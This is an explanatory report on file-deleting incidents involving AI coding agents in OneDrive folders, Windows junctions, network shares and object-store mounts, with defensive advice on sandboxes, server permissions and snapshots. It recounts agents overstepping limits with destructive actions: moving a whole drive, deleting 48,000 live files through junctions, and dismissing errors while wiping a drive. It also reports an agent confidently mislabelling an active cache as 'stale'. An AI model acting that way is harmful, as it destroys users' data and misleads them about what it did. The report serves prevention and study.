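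It also has a weakness, because both folders are on the same computer and an agent with access to his files could delete from either. A backup disk that stays plugged in may be exposed in the same way, unless the backup program or the operating system protects its contents, but an agent can't delete anything from a disk while it is disconnected.

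## Moves and writes in OneDrive folders: three user reports

Moving a file into a cloud folder, unlike copying it, leaves its owner with only one file, and the sync client may later keep that file's contents only in the cloud. One user reports that Cursor moved a whole drive when asked to copy one project. Two other OneDrive users report different problems. One says they deleted a cache folder that was still in use, and the other says their agent wrote to a new folder that soon vanished.

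### A backup that emptied a drive

*Critical Data Mismanagement and Accidental 100GB Migration by AI Agent*, a post on Cursor's support forum, describes an incident on 10 May 2026. The user told the agent: "Create a backup of the ERP project to OneDrive every 15 minutes." ERP (enterprise resource planning) software runs a company's accounts, stock and sales. The project was on the user's D: drive.

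The user reports that the agent moved the entire drive, over 100 GB, into a synced folder and left only placeholders. Sales data, dealer records and what appear to be tax filings were missing from their usual paths, which disrupted the business. The sync also tied up the computer.

The agent apparently chose the drive instead of the project and moved files instead of copying them. The table shows how these two mistakes combine for a hypothetical 2 GB project on a drive that holds 100 GB.

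| What the agent does | Left on D: | Added to the OneDrive folder |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the project | 100 GB | 2 GB |
| Moves the project | 98 GB | 2 GB |
| Copies the drive | 100 GB | 100 GB |
| Moves the drive | Nothing | 100 GB |

Copying the whole drive would still have uploaded private records, but the company's programs would have found their data where they expected it.

The user thinks the agent took the request as an order to migrate the parent drive. But the post doesn't include the command, and the thread ends after Cursor's staff asked for it. The agent may have run a move command, written a faulty script or changed a OneDrive setting.

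A OneDrive setting is a possible cause, because OneDrive's Backup feature also moves files. Microsoft's *Back up your folders with OneDrive* warns that after a particular setup error, users may find the original locations empty and their files in OneDrive folders with the same names. Backup covers only the standard folders, but people can move those to another drive. One Windows user, who mentions no agent, had moved theirs to D:, and the folders there disappeared after they turned off OneDrive's backup. This would explain the Cursor case only if nearly everything on the drive was in relocated standard folders.

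When files are moved into OneDrive, their contents are at first still on the disk, inside the OneDrive folder, although Microsoft's *Upload photos and files to OneDrive* describes the move as "removing them from your computer". Windows can later dehydrate the files, leaving placeholders, if space runs short. An extra 100 GB could have caused that if the OneDrive folder was on a smaller C: drive.

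Finding placeholders would also be fairly good news, because OneDrive should remove a file's contents from the computer only after uploading them. At 2.5 MB per second, 100 GB takes about 11 hours to upload. Until the upload finishes, some files would exist only on the computer, and a hasty clean-up could destroy them.

### Cursor's reply

A Cursor staff member replied that the data was almost certainly recoverable if the agent had moved the files rather than deleted them. They told the user to make OneDrive download everything, either by turning off Files On-Demand or choosing "Always keep on this device", and to check both of OneDrive's recycle bins. The user could copy the files back to D: once the downloads had finished. Copying the placeholders before then could have repeated the failure in the legal documents case.

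The staff member also advised against saving anything new to the D: drive in the meantime. If the agent had deleted some files after all, new data could overwrite the space they had occupied. The downloads need 100 GB of free space on the disk with the OneDrive folder, and another 100 GB on the D: drive if that is a different disk.

To prevent a repeat, the staff member suggested turning off automatic terminal commands or blocking commands such as `Move-Item`, and using Plan mode to review risky operations before they run. They also recommended regular backups to a separate disk or another cloud service. A review would have helped only if the user had noticed that the source was `D:\` instead of the project's folder, a difference of a few characters.

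### A cache with 93 GB in it

A Mac user found two hidden OneDrive folders, one of 52 GB and one of 93 GB. They had reinstalled OneDrive and now had two copies of the app, "OneDrive" and "OneDrive(2)". They asked Claude which folder was still in use. Claude looked at modification dates and storage sizes and labelled the 93 GB folder "Stale" in a table.

The user ran `rm -rf` on that folder and deleted the cache of the active installation, so OneDrive prompted them to sign in again. Their files survived because OneDrive had already uploaded them all, which the user admits they had not checked.

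The cause is clearer here than in the Cursor case, because the user published the command and Claude's admission that it had confused the two folders. The user blames the table's confident wording and their own decision to act on it without checking. They had told Claude which app they had signed out of, but neither folder's name contains "(2)", so someone still had to find out which app used which folder.

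The user now thinks listing the folder's contents would have revealed the mistake in 30 seconds. But if both installations had synced the same account, the two listings might have looked alike. The `lsof` command, which shows the files that running programs have open, would have been a more direct check.

Deleting OneDrive's Mac cache could be riskier than deleting an ordinary cache, because it could contain more than copies that a program can fetch again. In a 2022 blog post, Microsoft's OneDrive architect Jack Nichols explained that the cache held a replica of the user's whole file tree. Most of the files in it were dataless and took up no space, but the exceptions included files the user had pinned and changes on their way to or from the cloud.

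The 93 GB was therefore probably mostly pinned or previously downloaded files, which were also stored in the account. But the cache could also have held a document saved a minute before the deletion and still waiting to upload. A listing would not have shown which files had uploaded. Nichols told users not to modify the folder. Once everything has uploaded, unlinking the Mac from OneDrive is a safer way to retire an old installation, because the app then removes the cached files itself.

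Nichols acknowledged that a pinned file in OneDrive's visible folder might have a "not downloaded" icon even though its contents were safe in the cache.

Microsoft plans to roll out a replacement from September to late November 2026, according to its *OneDrive macOS Native Sync Engine*. The announcement describes the new version's hidden folder as containing little besides metadata, such as file names and dates, though it still holds copies of new or changed files until they have uploaded. The folder is much smaller than before, but a larger share of the file data in it may not be in the cloud yet.

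### A folder that vanished after 30 seconds

A developer's agent created a folder in OneDrive, wrote a blog post into it and confirmed that the write had succeeded. Thirty seconds later, the folder and the post were gone. This happened three times in one session before the agent saved its work to a different path.

The agent correctly confirmed the write, but a successful write means only that the operating system has accepted the data. The sync client still has to detect the file and upload it, and the service has to accept it. For example, Microsoft says that OneDrive does not allow question marks in file names, although a Mac does. A file that uploads successfully may still be changed in the process. Nichols wrote that OneDrive turns a Mac's symbolic link into a plain text file containing the path the link points to.

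The developer believes that OneDrive compared the disk with the account, found no such folder in the account, and deleted the local one to match. They argue that this is normal behavior, not a bug. But if OneDrive normally deleted any local folder that was missing from the account, nobody could create a new OneDrive folder on their computer.

The client's record of earlier syncs, which helps it detect deletions, also lets it recognize a new folder. In simplified form, the rules are:

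| On this disk | In the account | In the client's record | What the client should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | Upload it, because it is new here |
| Yes | No | Yes | Delete it here, because someone deleted it elsewhere |
| No | Yes | Yes | Delete it from the account, because someone deleted it here |
| No | Yes | No | Download it, because it is new elsewhere |

The agent's folder was new, so OneDrive should have uploaded it. If OneDrive deleted it instead, the client's record may have been wrong, perhaps because the client listed the folder as synced before the upload finished. The developer's references to macOS suggest they were using the Mac version, and Microsoft has since blamed that version's hidden cache for many of its reliability problems. But the developer doesn't provide a OneDrive log, so another program or device could have deleted the folder.

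The developer also says that OneDrive checks for changes every 30 to 60 seconds, while an agent can create a folder and several files in less than a second. This explains how the agent could finish before OneDrive reacted, but not why OneDrive would delete the result. Because of the delay, reading a file back immediately would succeed even if OneDrive deleted it later. To confirm that the post had reached the cloud, the agent would have had to wait and then check the OneDrive account itself.

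### How Desktop and Documents come to be synced

These three users knew that they were working with OneDrive. Others may not know that their Documents folder syncs with a cloud account.

On Windows, the syncing often starts during setup. Windows Central's *Microsoft isn't deleting your Windows 11 files* reports that in version 25H2, released in September 2025, signing in to a new PC with a Microsoft account turns on OneDrive's folder backup by default. In a clean installation, setup shows a message about the backup but no option to keep files only on the PC. Pixel Magazine's *Windows 11 ativa cópia OneDrive por defeito e atrasa o teu PC* (2026) describes the same default in November 2026.

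Backup changes the path of Documents, for example from `C:\Users\Ana\Documents` to `C:\Users\Ana\OneDrive\Documents`. According to Windows Central, the old folder remains but is empty. An agent that assumes the old path could save a report where Ana won't look for it, or find the empty folder and conclude that her documents are gone.

In *Accidentally deleted ALL of my files*, a post on a Microsoft forum, a user describes deleting their OneDrive folder because they kept saving things there by mistake. This also deleted Documents and Videos. The data was too large for the Recycle Bin, and most of the files did not appear when the user signed in to OneDrive online. They may have signed in to the wrong account, since they mention a second OneDrive path on the computer. No agent was involved, but an agent told to delete the folder could easily have made the same mistake.

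Microsoft may be making it easier to refuse backup. TechSpot's *Windows may finally take no for an answer* (2026) reports that an "Opt out of backup" button has appeared in a full-screen Windows prompt that used to offer only "Continue" or a reminder in three days. A Microsoft support representative had earlier said that choosing this option does not change existing sync settings, so folders that already sync will keep syncing.

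Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft now forces automatic OneDrive backups* contrasts Microsoft with Apple, which requires Mac users to turn on iCloud syncing for Desktop and Documents themselves. If the user later turns syncing off, Apple leaves the files in iCloud Drive and creates new Desktop and Documents folders in the home folder. An agent returning to `~/Documents` may then find a different folder at the same path. OneDrive can also back up these two folders on a Mac, so a folder's name doesn't show which company, if any, has its files.

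Some agent programs save their work in Documents without the user choosing that folder. In *Codex Desktop should not automatically create date-based folders in Documents*, a user complains that Codex creates a folder there for each conversation. Anthropic's *Data storage* says that older installations of Claude Desktop save interactive pages and the results of scheduled tasks in `~/Documents/Claude/`. Newer ones use `~/Claude/`, which is outside Documents.

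Automatic syncing can help after an accident. In *CRITICAL BUG*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user reports that the Antigravity agent wiped their C: drive. The agent suggested checking OneDrive from another device, because Desktop and Documents had very likely synced there. This guess was reasonable given how Windows sets up new PCs.

### Who else receives the file

When an agent writes a file in a synced folder, the provider receives a copy and may scan it. A Windows Central reader says Microsoft blocked his OneDrive over potential child abuse the morning after he photographed his children at home. He believes an automated scan misread the picture. He also lost access to his email and years of purchases, and Microsoft upheld the ban on appeal. This is only his account, and he took the photo himself, but an agent that collects images in a synced Pictures folder could expose its user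 to the same risk with pictures the user has never seen.

Other people may receive the file too. OneDrive lets a user add a shortcut to a colleague's shared folder, which then appears among the user's own folders. Suppose an agent saves a log containing a customer's password in `OneDrive\Budget`, a folder that a colleague shares with 12 people. Once the client uploads the log, all 12 can open it. If the agent deletes the log ten minutes later, the deletion syncs too, but any copies people have saved elsewhere remain, and OneDrive's recycle bin may keep the log for weeks.

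Moving files can disclose far more than a single log. If the Cursor user's account is right, the agent sent over 100 GB of files to Microsoft, including business records that the user had not asked it to upload. The user doesn't say whether the destination folder was shared. If it was, other people with access could have opened the records too, and moving the files back to D: would not delete any copies they had made.

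## Links that lead out of the working folder: the 48,000-file deletion

In September 2026, a developer asked Claude Code to test repairs on a copy of a project and leave the original alone. The copy contained junctions, which are Windows links to folders, that led back to the original. When Claude Code deleted the old copy to build a new one, it also deleted about 48,000 files from the original.

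### The test copy

The developer described the loss in a Reddit post. The post was gone by the time TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* covered it on 25 September, so the details come from news reports.

The project was software for analyzing historical stock-options data. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), which retells a later TechRadar article, the developer told Claude Code to copy the files it needed, fix and test the copies, and leave the working environment unchanged. The first 10 of 11 repair jobs went well. The last was to rebuild the test environment, known as the mirror.

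Antipov (2026) reports in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* that an existing script could not update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old mirror. The mirror contained 614 junctions. The reports don't explain why it had so many, but they may have been used to save disk space, since a junction takes up almost none and a copy of years of market data could take up a lot.

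The script logged 55,550 deleted files. Of these, 7,332 belonged to the old mirror, and the developer believes the other 48,218 were live project files. The deletion took 103 seconds, or about 468 live files per second. At that rate, someone who stopped the script after ten seconds would already have lost more than 4,600 live files.

The agent then told the developer to stop and read its message. "I broke something," it wrote, as quoted in *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026). By then the script had finished. According to Antipov, nobody has independently confirmed the size of the loss.

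### Why Git could not restore the files

Developers can often recover deleted files from Git, but the script had also damaged `.git`, the hidden folder where Git keeps its records. InternetUA reports that the index, a list of the files Git tracks, survived, but the stored contents and history did not. Git could still list thousands of file names but could not restore the files.

This damage may reflect the mirror's layout, but that is only a guess because the reports don't list where the junctions led. Git stores the index as a single file directly inside `.git` and keeps most file contents in a subfolder called `objects`. If the mirror had its own `.git` folder with a junction to the live `objects` folder, the script would have destroyed the contents and left the live index intact.

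The developer admitted to having no current copy in a remote repository, which is a Git project stored on another machine or a service such as GitHub, though an older copy may have existed. Reddit users suggested file-recovery programs and Windows shadow copies, which are earlier snapshots of a disk, but the reports don't mention whether the developer recovered anything. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes the file history as unrecoverable.

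### Links, junctions and bind mounts

A hard link is a second name for the same file. If `report.txt` has a hard link called `copy.txt`, the disk holds the contents once, and neither name is the original. Deleting one name leaves the file available under the other. If a program overwrites the contents through one name, the change appears under both. Hard links work only for files, and only within one volume, such as a single disk partition.

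Symbolic links and junctions only point to another location. Windows normally requires administrator rights or a developer setting to create a symbolic link but not a junction, so development tools on Windows often use junctions.

A bind mount is a Linux feature that makes an existing folder appear at a second place in the folder tree. Containers, which run programs in partial isolation from the rest of a computer, often use bind mounts to reach the user's project. A bind mount looks like any other folder to an ordinary deletion command because it isn't a link on the disk.

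| Type | Deleting the link or mount itself | Deleting everything inside it |
|---|---|---|
| Hard link | One name goes, and the file stays under its other names | Does not apply, because it works only for files |
| Symbolic link to a folder | The link goes, and the folder stays | The real files go |
| Junction | The junction goes, and the folder stays | The real files go |
| Bind mount | Linux refuses while the mount is active | The real files go |

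Windows can remove a junction without touching the files in the folder it leads to. Its basic call for removing a folder, `RemoveDirectory`, requires an ordinary folder to be empty. But according to Microsoft's documentation, the call removes a junction even if the folder it leads to still has files in it. A deletion tool therefore has to empty ordinary folders before removing them, but if it does the same with a junction, it will delete the files in the folder the junction leads to.

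### Two tools, one target

Suppose a project has a live folder and a mirror, and the mirror has one file of its own:

```
C:\work\
├── live\
│   └── prices\
│       ├── 2024.csv
│       └── 2025.csv
└── mirror\
    ├── test.py
    └── prices\     (junction to C:\work\live\prices)
```

A user tells two tools to delete `C:\work\mirror`. One tool checks for links before it opens a folder. It detects that `prices` is a junction, removes the junction, deletes `test.py`, and then removes the empty `mirror` folder. Both price files are still in `live`.

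The other tool checks only whether each entry is a folder:

1. It finds that `prices` is a folder, since Windows marks junctions as folders too.
2. It lists the contents and finds `2024.csv` and `2025.csv`.
3. It deletes both files, which removes them from `live\prices`.
4. It removes the junction, `test.py` and the `mirror` folder.

Both tools remove the mirror and finish without an error. An agent that checked only that the mirror was gone would not notice that the second tool had also deleted two live files.

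Tools differ in this way, and sometimes so do versions of the same tool. Until version 3.8, released in 2019, Python's standard function for deleting a folder tree, `shutil.rmtree`, also deleted the contents of a junction's target on Windows. According to Microsoft's documentation, PowerShell's `Get-ChildItem`, which lists files, shows symbolic links to folders but does not enter them unless the user adds `-FollowSymlink`, while the copying tool `robocopy` includes junctions unless the user adds `/xj`. An agent that learned the behavior of one tool could easily make a mistake with the other.

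The news reports don't include the agent's script or name its programming language. Antipov, citing the developer's analysis, says the script deleted the files behind the junctions but left the junctions in place. It may have first listed every file it could reach from the mirror and then deleted them one at a time. If so, checking whether each file was a link before deleting it would not have helped, because a file behind a junction is an ordinary file and only the folder above it is a link.

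### The worktree case

In a similar accident, Claude Code was removing worktrees from a project when it followed junctions and permanently deleted folders in the user's Windows profile. Zhong and colleagues, who finished collecting their reports in March 2026, list the accident as entry R98 and cite issue 29249 on Claude Code's public tracker.

A worktree is an additional working copy of a Git project in its own folder. Agents often use worktrees to keep simultaneous tasks from interfering with each other, and removing one afterwards is routine. The project in R98 was a monorepo (a single repository holding several software packages) and used the package manager pnpm. To avoid storing the same package many times, pnpm links to shared copies, and on Windows it uses junctions to link folders.

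A Windows profile is the user's personal folder, such as `C:\Users\Ana`, and usually contains Desktop, Documents and program settings. The one-line entry doesn't explain how the deletion reached the profile from the project. The junctions pnpm creates normally connect packages to each other, so another junction may have been responsible. *How to Stop Claude Code from Deleting Your Files* (yurukusa, 2026) describes a third case in two sentences. A junction made a project subfolder lead to the user's whole home folder, and Claude deleted the home folder too. The post promotes its author's own safety tool and gives no further evidence.

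Anthropic later fixed a bug that matches the worktree case. On Windows, removing a worktree that contained a junction or a symbolic link to a folder could delete files outside the worktree. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.204 to v2.1.205 Major Updates* (2026) dates the fix to 8 July and calls the bug a data-loss risk. The fix is probably related to issue 29249, but this is unconfirmed because the release note does not mention the issue.

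The developer with the mirror lost their files more than two months after this fix. Even an up-to-date copy of Claude Code might not have prevented the loss, because Anthropic had repaired the program's built-in worktree removal, while in September the agent wrote a new deletion script and apparently made the same mistake in it.

### Who should have prevented the loss?

Most Reddit users blamed the developer. The discussion drew more than 1,400 replies in five days. According to a bot's summary quoted by InternetUA, people harshly criticized the developer for neglecting basic development practices. Commenters said the developer should have used Git and regularly sent the files to a remote repository before letting an agent work on them.

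*Critical incident* is a thread on Cursor's forum about a deleted Documents folder. A reply, apparently from Cursor, repeats the advice the company gave after the OneDrive migration and also recommends using Git and running destructive jobs on a separate or virtual machine.

The criticism about backups is fair, because a recent copy elsewhere would have reduced a serious loss to an inconvenience, whatever mistake the agent had made. But a remote repository would have saved only the files that the developer had added to Git and uploaded. Developers often leave large data files out of Git, and a project built on historical market data may have had many such files, which would have needed an ordinary backup.

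The developer had also asked the agent to work on a copy as a precaution. In *When an AI agent gets filesystem access* (claudenews, 2026), a pseudonymous blogger argues that many developers would not think of junctions until one had caused them trouble. The blogger accepts that users need remote version control, but wants products to refuse to touch folders whose links lead outside the expected workspace unless the user has explicitly allowed it.

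Whether such a rule would have prevented the deletion depends on which folder it protects. The reports don't identify the folder where the developer started Claude Code. If it was the live project, or a folder containing both the project and the mirror, the files behind the junctions were inside the workspace and the rule would have allowed the deletion. A narrower rule, under which deleting the mirror could remove only files actually stored in it, would have worked in either case. The program would have to apply this rule to every folder it entered, because the path of the mirror itself looked harmless.

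A rule like this would rarely inconvenience users. People sometimes want a search to follow links, but someone who deletes a test copy almost never wants to delete the original as well, and anyone who does can name the original in a separate command. The July fix also suggests that Anthropic regards at least some deletions through links as faults in its product. Users can reasonably expect such a rule in addition to backups, which remain necessary because the rule would not stop an agent from deleting the wrong ordinary folder.

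A deletion can also reach files outside its target folder without following a link. In *[Windows] Agent Shell*, a Cursor user reports that a quoting error in a command led an agent to delete files across a whole D: drive. The error messages listed paths outside the target folder, but the agent dismissed the messages as a harmless clean-up failure. A program that stopped at the first such path might have saved much of the drive.

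Later, on 30 October, Anthropic added a Claude Code setting that makes three of its built-in file tools refuse paths outside the working folders. The announcement doesn't mention shell commands, which an agent would normally use to run a script like the one that emptied the mirror. Claude Code's built-in sandbox can restrict shell commands, but Antipov points out that it doesn't work on Windows without WSL2, a Linux environment that runs inside Windows.

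### Where else the junctions could have led

As far as the reports show, all the files lost in the mirror and worktree cases were on the users' own computers. If the junctions had led to a synced folder, the script would still have deleted the files, and the sync client would then have passed on all 48,218 deletions. The developer might have been better off in that case, because the provider would probably have kept the deleted files for a few weeks.

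A Windows symbolic link, unlike a junction, can also point to a folder on a server. A script that followed such a link would delete the server's files.

The worktree case came closer to having a remote effect, because OneDrive normally puts its folder inside the user's Windows profile. In their entry, Zhong and colleagues don't mention OneDrive or list the folders that Claude Code deleted. But on a new PC with OneDrive's default backup turned on, a deletion that reached the profile could also remove the user's documents from the cloud.

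## Network shares and FUSE mounts: the deleted television edit

On 14 October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted a finished television season from a production company's server, weeks before the premiere. The broadcaster says AI was not involved. Nobody has said publicly whether the deletion went through a network share. But many production teams keep their work on one, and an agent on any computer connected to a share can delete files from it.

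### What is known about the lost season

The show is the second season of *The Challenge Sverige*, the Swedish version of an MTV reality competition. Unnamed sources told Aftonbladet that the production company Mastiff had given an agent access to its server, and that the agent deleted the completed edits there (Gil, 2026, *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*). *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) puts the loss at many hundreds of days of work. The broadcaster, TV4, has moved the premiere from 22 November to 2027.

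TV4's account became firmer within about a day. At first its press officer said only that Mastiff had reported a "technical failure", and Örn adds that TV4 did not know about the AI claim. Its program director, Mia Lindqvist, then said it was unclear what had happened, but objected to the suggestion that an agent had acted on its own. Finally, TV4 told Aftonbladet that it had investigated and that the cause was "the human factor" at Mastiff and "not AI". In *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, Priestley (2026) treats that statement as settling the matter.

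An AI agent may not have deleted the edit. The claim that one did rests on anonymous sources, but TV4 has not published the investigation behind its denial. TV4's phrase "the human factor" could also describe a person who gave an agent too much access, although "not AI" seems meant to exclude that. Headlines often stated the claim more confidently than the evidence supported. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* acknowledges that no report explains what the agent was doing on the server, and guesses from its permissions that it managed files. Euronews phrased its headline, *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026), as a question.

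If there was an agent, its "access to the server" could have meant that it ran on an editor's workstation with the server's folder mounted, that it logged in to the server itself, or that it used the interface of a media-management program. An agent on a workstation would normally have had only the editor's rights, while one running on the server as an administrator could also have deleted the backups.

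Both sides agree that nobody could restore the edit. Lindqvist called the failed backup "the big problem" but said the raw footage survived, so Mastiff can cut the season again. Editing programs usually store the cuts in a project file that is tiny compared with the footage. A daily copy of that file, kept somewhere else, might have saved much of the work, whoever or whatever deleted the original.

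### Few other public cases

There are few clear public reports of agents deleting files through a network share. Among entries R1 to R277 in Zhong and colleagues' list, only R126 names a network share, and it describes a sandbox that failed to start, not a deletion.

One possible case is *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a post on OpenAI's forum. A user asked Codex to move a project folder and then found that other files in `X:\Nekolyst Projects` were gone. The user credits a NAS and Syncthing, apparently for getting the files back. A NAS (network-attached storage) is a small file server for a home or office, and Syncthing is a program that keeps folders in sync across devices. The X: drive might be a share on the NAS, or a local drive that Syncthing copied to it. Syncthing normally copies deletions to the other devices, so the NAS probably kept old versions or snapshots.

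Other cases may go unrecognized because people who report a wiped drive often give only its letter, which Windows can assign to either a local disk or a network share. Such cases could also actually be rare, because many developers keep their projects on a local disk for speed.

### How a server deletes a file

Suppose an agent runs `rm /mnt/team/report.txt` on a Linux laptop, where `/mnt/team` is an NFS share:

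1. The laptop's NFS client, which is part of the operating system, finds the server's identifier for the `team` folder.
2. It sends the server a `REMOVE` request with that identifier, the name `report.txt` and, in the traditional setup, the user's numeric ID.
3. The server checks whether that ID may change the folder. On Unix systems, deleting a file normally requires permission to write to its folder, not to the file.
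4. The server removes the file from its own disk and replies.
5. `rm` finishes without printing anything.

The request doesn't contain the name of the program that made it. A server's log can therefore show which account deleted the file and from which computer, but not whether a person or an agent ran the command.

To delete a file over SMB, the client opens it with permission to delete it, marks it for deletion and closes it. The server applies the rights of the account the user signed in with. If a colleague has a document open in Word, the server will usually refuse to delete it. NFS offers less protection because the server can delete a file while a colleague on another computer is using it. The colleague's program may then fail with the error "Stale file handle".

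Files deleted from a network share usually don't go to the desktop trash, even when a person deletes them. File Explorer warns that it will permanently delete a file on a network drive, and Finder gives a similar warning for most shares. Many NAS devices have their own recycle bin. Samba, the program that provides SMB shares on most Linux servers, has an optional module that moves deleted files into a special folder.

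A server-side bin protects files from agents better than the desktop trash does, because it also catches files deleted with `rm`. But Samba's module doesn't catch deletions made over NFS, and it doesn't save the old contents of overwritten files. The bin is often an ordinary folder inside the share, so an agent trying to free space could empty it.

### Old listings and late errors

Clients cache file information because requesting it from the server every time would be slow. A Linux NFS client by default reuses a file's details for between 3 and 60 seconds, and a Windows client keeps SMB folder listings for about 10 seconds. An agent may therefore miss a file that a colleague saved a moment ago. This is less dangerous for deletion than it sounds, because if the agent deletes every file it can see in a folder and then tries to delete the folder, the server will reject the folder deletion while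 the colleague's file is still there.

Overwriting is riskier. An agent might read a shared budget at 10:00 and write the whole file back at 10:40. If a colleague changed the budget at 10:20, the agent's write erases that change. The out-of-date copy was in the text the model had already received, not in the client's cache. Rereading the file just before writing would reduce the risk, but a colleague could still save a change between the read and the write.

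NFS clients also delay writes. The operating system can report success as soon as the data is in the laptop's memory. It sends the data to the server later, at the latest when the program closes the file. If the server's disk is full or the user has reached a quota, the error may not appear until then. A program that doesn't check whether the close succeeded will miss the error.

For example, an agent moves 10 GB of recordings to a share with 6 GB left. The `mv` command copies each file, checks for errors and only then deletes the original, so the recordings that don't fit stay on the laptop. A script written by the agent might try to copy everything, overlook the late errors and delete the whole source folder. About 4 GB of recordings would be lost, much as the legal documents were when Cowork made empty copies.

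If the connection drops during a delete, the agent can't tell whether the file is gone until the connection returns. Many NFS mounts keep retrying until the server answers, so `rm` may hang until the harness stops waiting for it. By then the server may already have deleted the file, and only its reply was lost.

When a network share is disconnected, its mount point, such as `/mnt/team`, is an ordinary local folder, and usually an empty one. An agent that saves a backup there fills the laptop's own disk. Backing up from a disconnected share with the copying tool `rsync` and its `--delete` option is worse. The option removes files from the destination that are missing from the source, so if the source looks empty, `rsync` deletes everything in the backup.

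### Remote services behind FUSE

With an NFS or SMB share, the operating system usually handles the protocol itself. With FUSE, an ordinary program converts file operations into requests to the remote service, and how well this works depends on how closely the service resembles a disk.

sshfs maps file operations closely to remote ones because it uses SFTP, which has its own requests for deleting, renaming and creating folders. Running `rm` on a file in the mount sends one SFTP request to remove it, and the remote computer applies the rights of the account that sshfs logged in with. If the user connects as the administrator, the agent has administrator rights over those files, even if it has an ordinary account on the laptop. By default sshfs delays writes, so an error may appear only when the program closes the file.

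Object stores such as Amazon S3 are less like disks. They keep each file as an object with a name such as `reports/2024/january.csv`. The slashes are just characters in the name, and a "folder" is a group of objects whose names start the same way. Most object stores also can't change part of an object, so a program generally has to store a whole new object to add one line to a 1 GB log.

rclone, a tool that connects to dozens of cloud services, can present such a store as a mount. It has several caching modes. In the one called `writes`, a program writes to a cache on the local disk, and rclone starts the upload about five seconds after the program closes the file. By then the agent's command has already reported success. If the upload fails, rclone tries again later and records the error in its own log, where the agent is unlikely to look.

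As with OneDrive, reading the file back doesn't prove that it has been uploaded, because rclone can read it from the cache. An agent could copy a folder to the mount, check that every byte matches, and delete the originals while the uploads were still waiting. rclone would normally finish the uploads, even after a restart with the same settings. But if the agent cleared `~/.cache` to free more space before they finished, it could destroy the only copies. Deleting OneDrive's cache on a Mac carried the same risk.

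### Renaming a folder of 1,000 objects

On a local disk, renaming a folder changes one entry, however many files are inside. S3's ordinary storage has no rename, so rclone has to copy each object to its new name and delete the old one. For a folder of 1,000 objects, the minimum is:

- 1 request to list the objects, since S3 returns up to 1,000 names at a time
- 1,000 requests to copy them
- 1,000 requests to delete the old ones

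The total is 2,001 requests, or more if the program checks each copy. S3 can delete up to 1,000 objects per request, so a program that made all the copies first could use only 1,002. S3 copies the files within Amazon's service, so the laptop doesn't have to download them. At 50 milliseconds per request, 2,001 requests take about 100 seconds one at a time, or 25 seconds if the program sends four at once.

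| Where the folder is | Requests to rename it | If the connection drops partway |
|---|---|---|
| Local disk | None | No effect |
| NFS share or sshfs mount | 1, apart from lookups | The folder has either the old name or the new one |
| S3 through rclone | At least 2,001 | The files may be divided between two folders |

Suppose the connection drops after 600 objects. The new folder now has 600 files and the old one has 400. The agent receives an error from `mv` and concludes that the rename failed, so it deletes the incomplete new folder before trying again. This destroys the only copies of 600 files. The same clean-up would be sensible after a failed copy, because the originals would all still be in place.

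Microsoft's and Google's object stores avoid the problem by renaming a whole folder in one step, if the customer chooses a storage type with real folders. Amazon's own mounting program, Mountpoint for Amazon S3, blocks deleting or overwriting existing objects unless the user enables those operations when mounting. This default would also stop an agent's stray `rm`, but many ordinary programs need to overwrite files and won't work with it.

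### Containers and the failed Codex sandbox

People often run agents in containers so that mistakes stay inside. The agent's changes to the container's own files disappear when the user deletes the container, but its changes to a folder mounted from the host computer remain, and that folder may itself be remote.

Suppose a user starts a container with `/mnt/team` from the host attached at `/work`. The agent runs `rm /work/report.txt`. The container shares the host's Linux kernel, which passes the request to its NFS client, and the server deletes the file. Deleting the container afterwards brings nothing back. (Folders shared with virtual machines take a longer route to the same server.)

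The container can also change whose rights apply. Programs in containers often run as root, the administrator account. By default, a Linux NFS server treats a remote root as an account with almost no rights, so it may refuse the deletion. If the program runs under user number 1000, a traditionally configured server applies the rights of its own user 1000, who may be a different person.

In R126 of Zhong and colleagues' list, a user's home directory was a link to an NFS mount. Universities and laboratories often set up home directories this way so that people find the same files on every machine. Codex's sandbox relied on Bubblewrap, a Linux tool that builds a restricted view of the file tree before a command starts. The sandbox failed, and Codex fell back to asking for permission.

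The link may have caused this, rather than the network. Two other entries report that Codex's sandbox failed over links when no network share was involved. In R163, Codex's settings folder was a link to another partition, and in R127, the folder for temporary files was a link. The three issue numbers are within 160 of each other, so the users probably ran into related faults around the same time.

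Nobody in R126 reports losing files, and asking the user is safer than silently running every command without a sandbox. But a person who approves running a command outside the sandbox gives it access to everything their account can reach, including the server. Zhong and colleagues found that repeated requests like this push people to turn the sandbox off altogether. Users with network home directories would then have the least protection, even though a mistake there can reach a server.

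### Protection on the server

A file server can refuse a request whatever the agent's computer does, which gives administrators some defenses that a laptop's owner lacks.

The simplest safeguard is a read-only export, where the server lets clients read a folder but rejects every change. An agent that only needs to search old footage or summarize reports can work normally with one. A user can also make a mount read-only on the laptop, but anyone with administrator rights on that laptop can reverse the setting. Neither setting prevents disclosure, since the agent can still read a confidential file and copy its contents elsewhere.

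An agent that has to write can have its own account on the server, with permission to change only one folder. In Mastiff's case, such an account might have been able to add subtitles to a delivery folder but not change the edit. However, if the user's own share is mounted on the same laptop and the agent runs under the user's local account, the agent can still change files through that mount. The agent therefore also needs a separate local account, or a machine where nobody has mounted the user's share. With separate server accounts, the server's log also lists the agent's deletions under the agent's own name.

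Snapshots help a team recover files after they have been damaged or deleted. A snapshot preserves a volume's contents at one moment, and the server keeps the old data when somebody later changes or deletes a file. With hourly snapshots, a team that notices a deletion in time usually loses at most an hour's work. Snapshots also protect overwritten files, which most recycle bins do not. In R274, Gemini CLI deleted a backup of a project's Git history during a clean-up, and the user could recover the history only from a snapshot made by the ZFS file system, which has this feature built in.

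Zhong and colleagues point out that restoring an entire file system may discard unrelated changes the user wants to keep. On a shared server those changes include other people's work, so it is usually better to copy only the missing files from the snapshot. Snapshots can also confuse an agent trying to free space. If it deletes 200 GB from a share whose snapshots still hold the files, the free space may barely change, and the agent may look for more to delete.

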